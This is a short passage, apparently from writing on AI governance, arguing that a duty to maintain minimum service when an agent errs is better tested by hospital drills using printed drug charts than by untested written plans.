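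A duty to maintain a minimum service is especially useful because it protects people even if nobody notices the agent's mistake in time to stop it. But an organisation could satisfy it with an untested written plan. A regulator could instead require a drill in which hospital wards work from printed drug charts for several hours and report how many doses they give late or wrongly.
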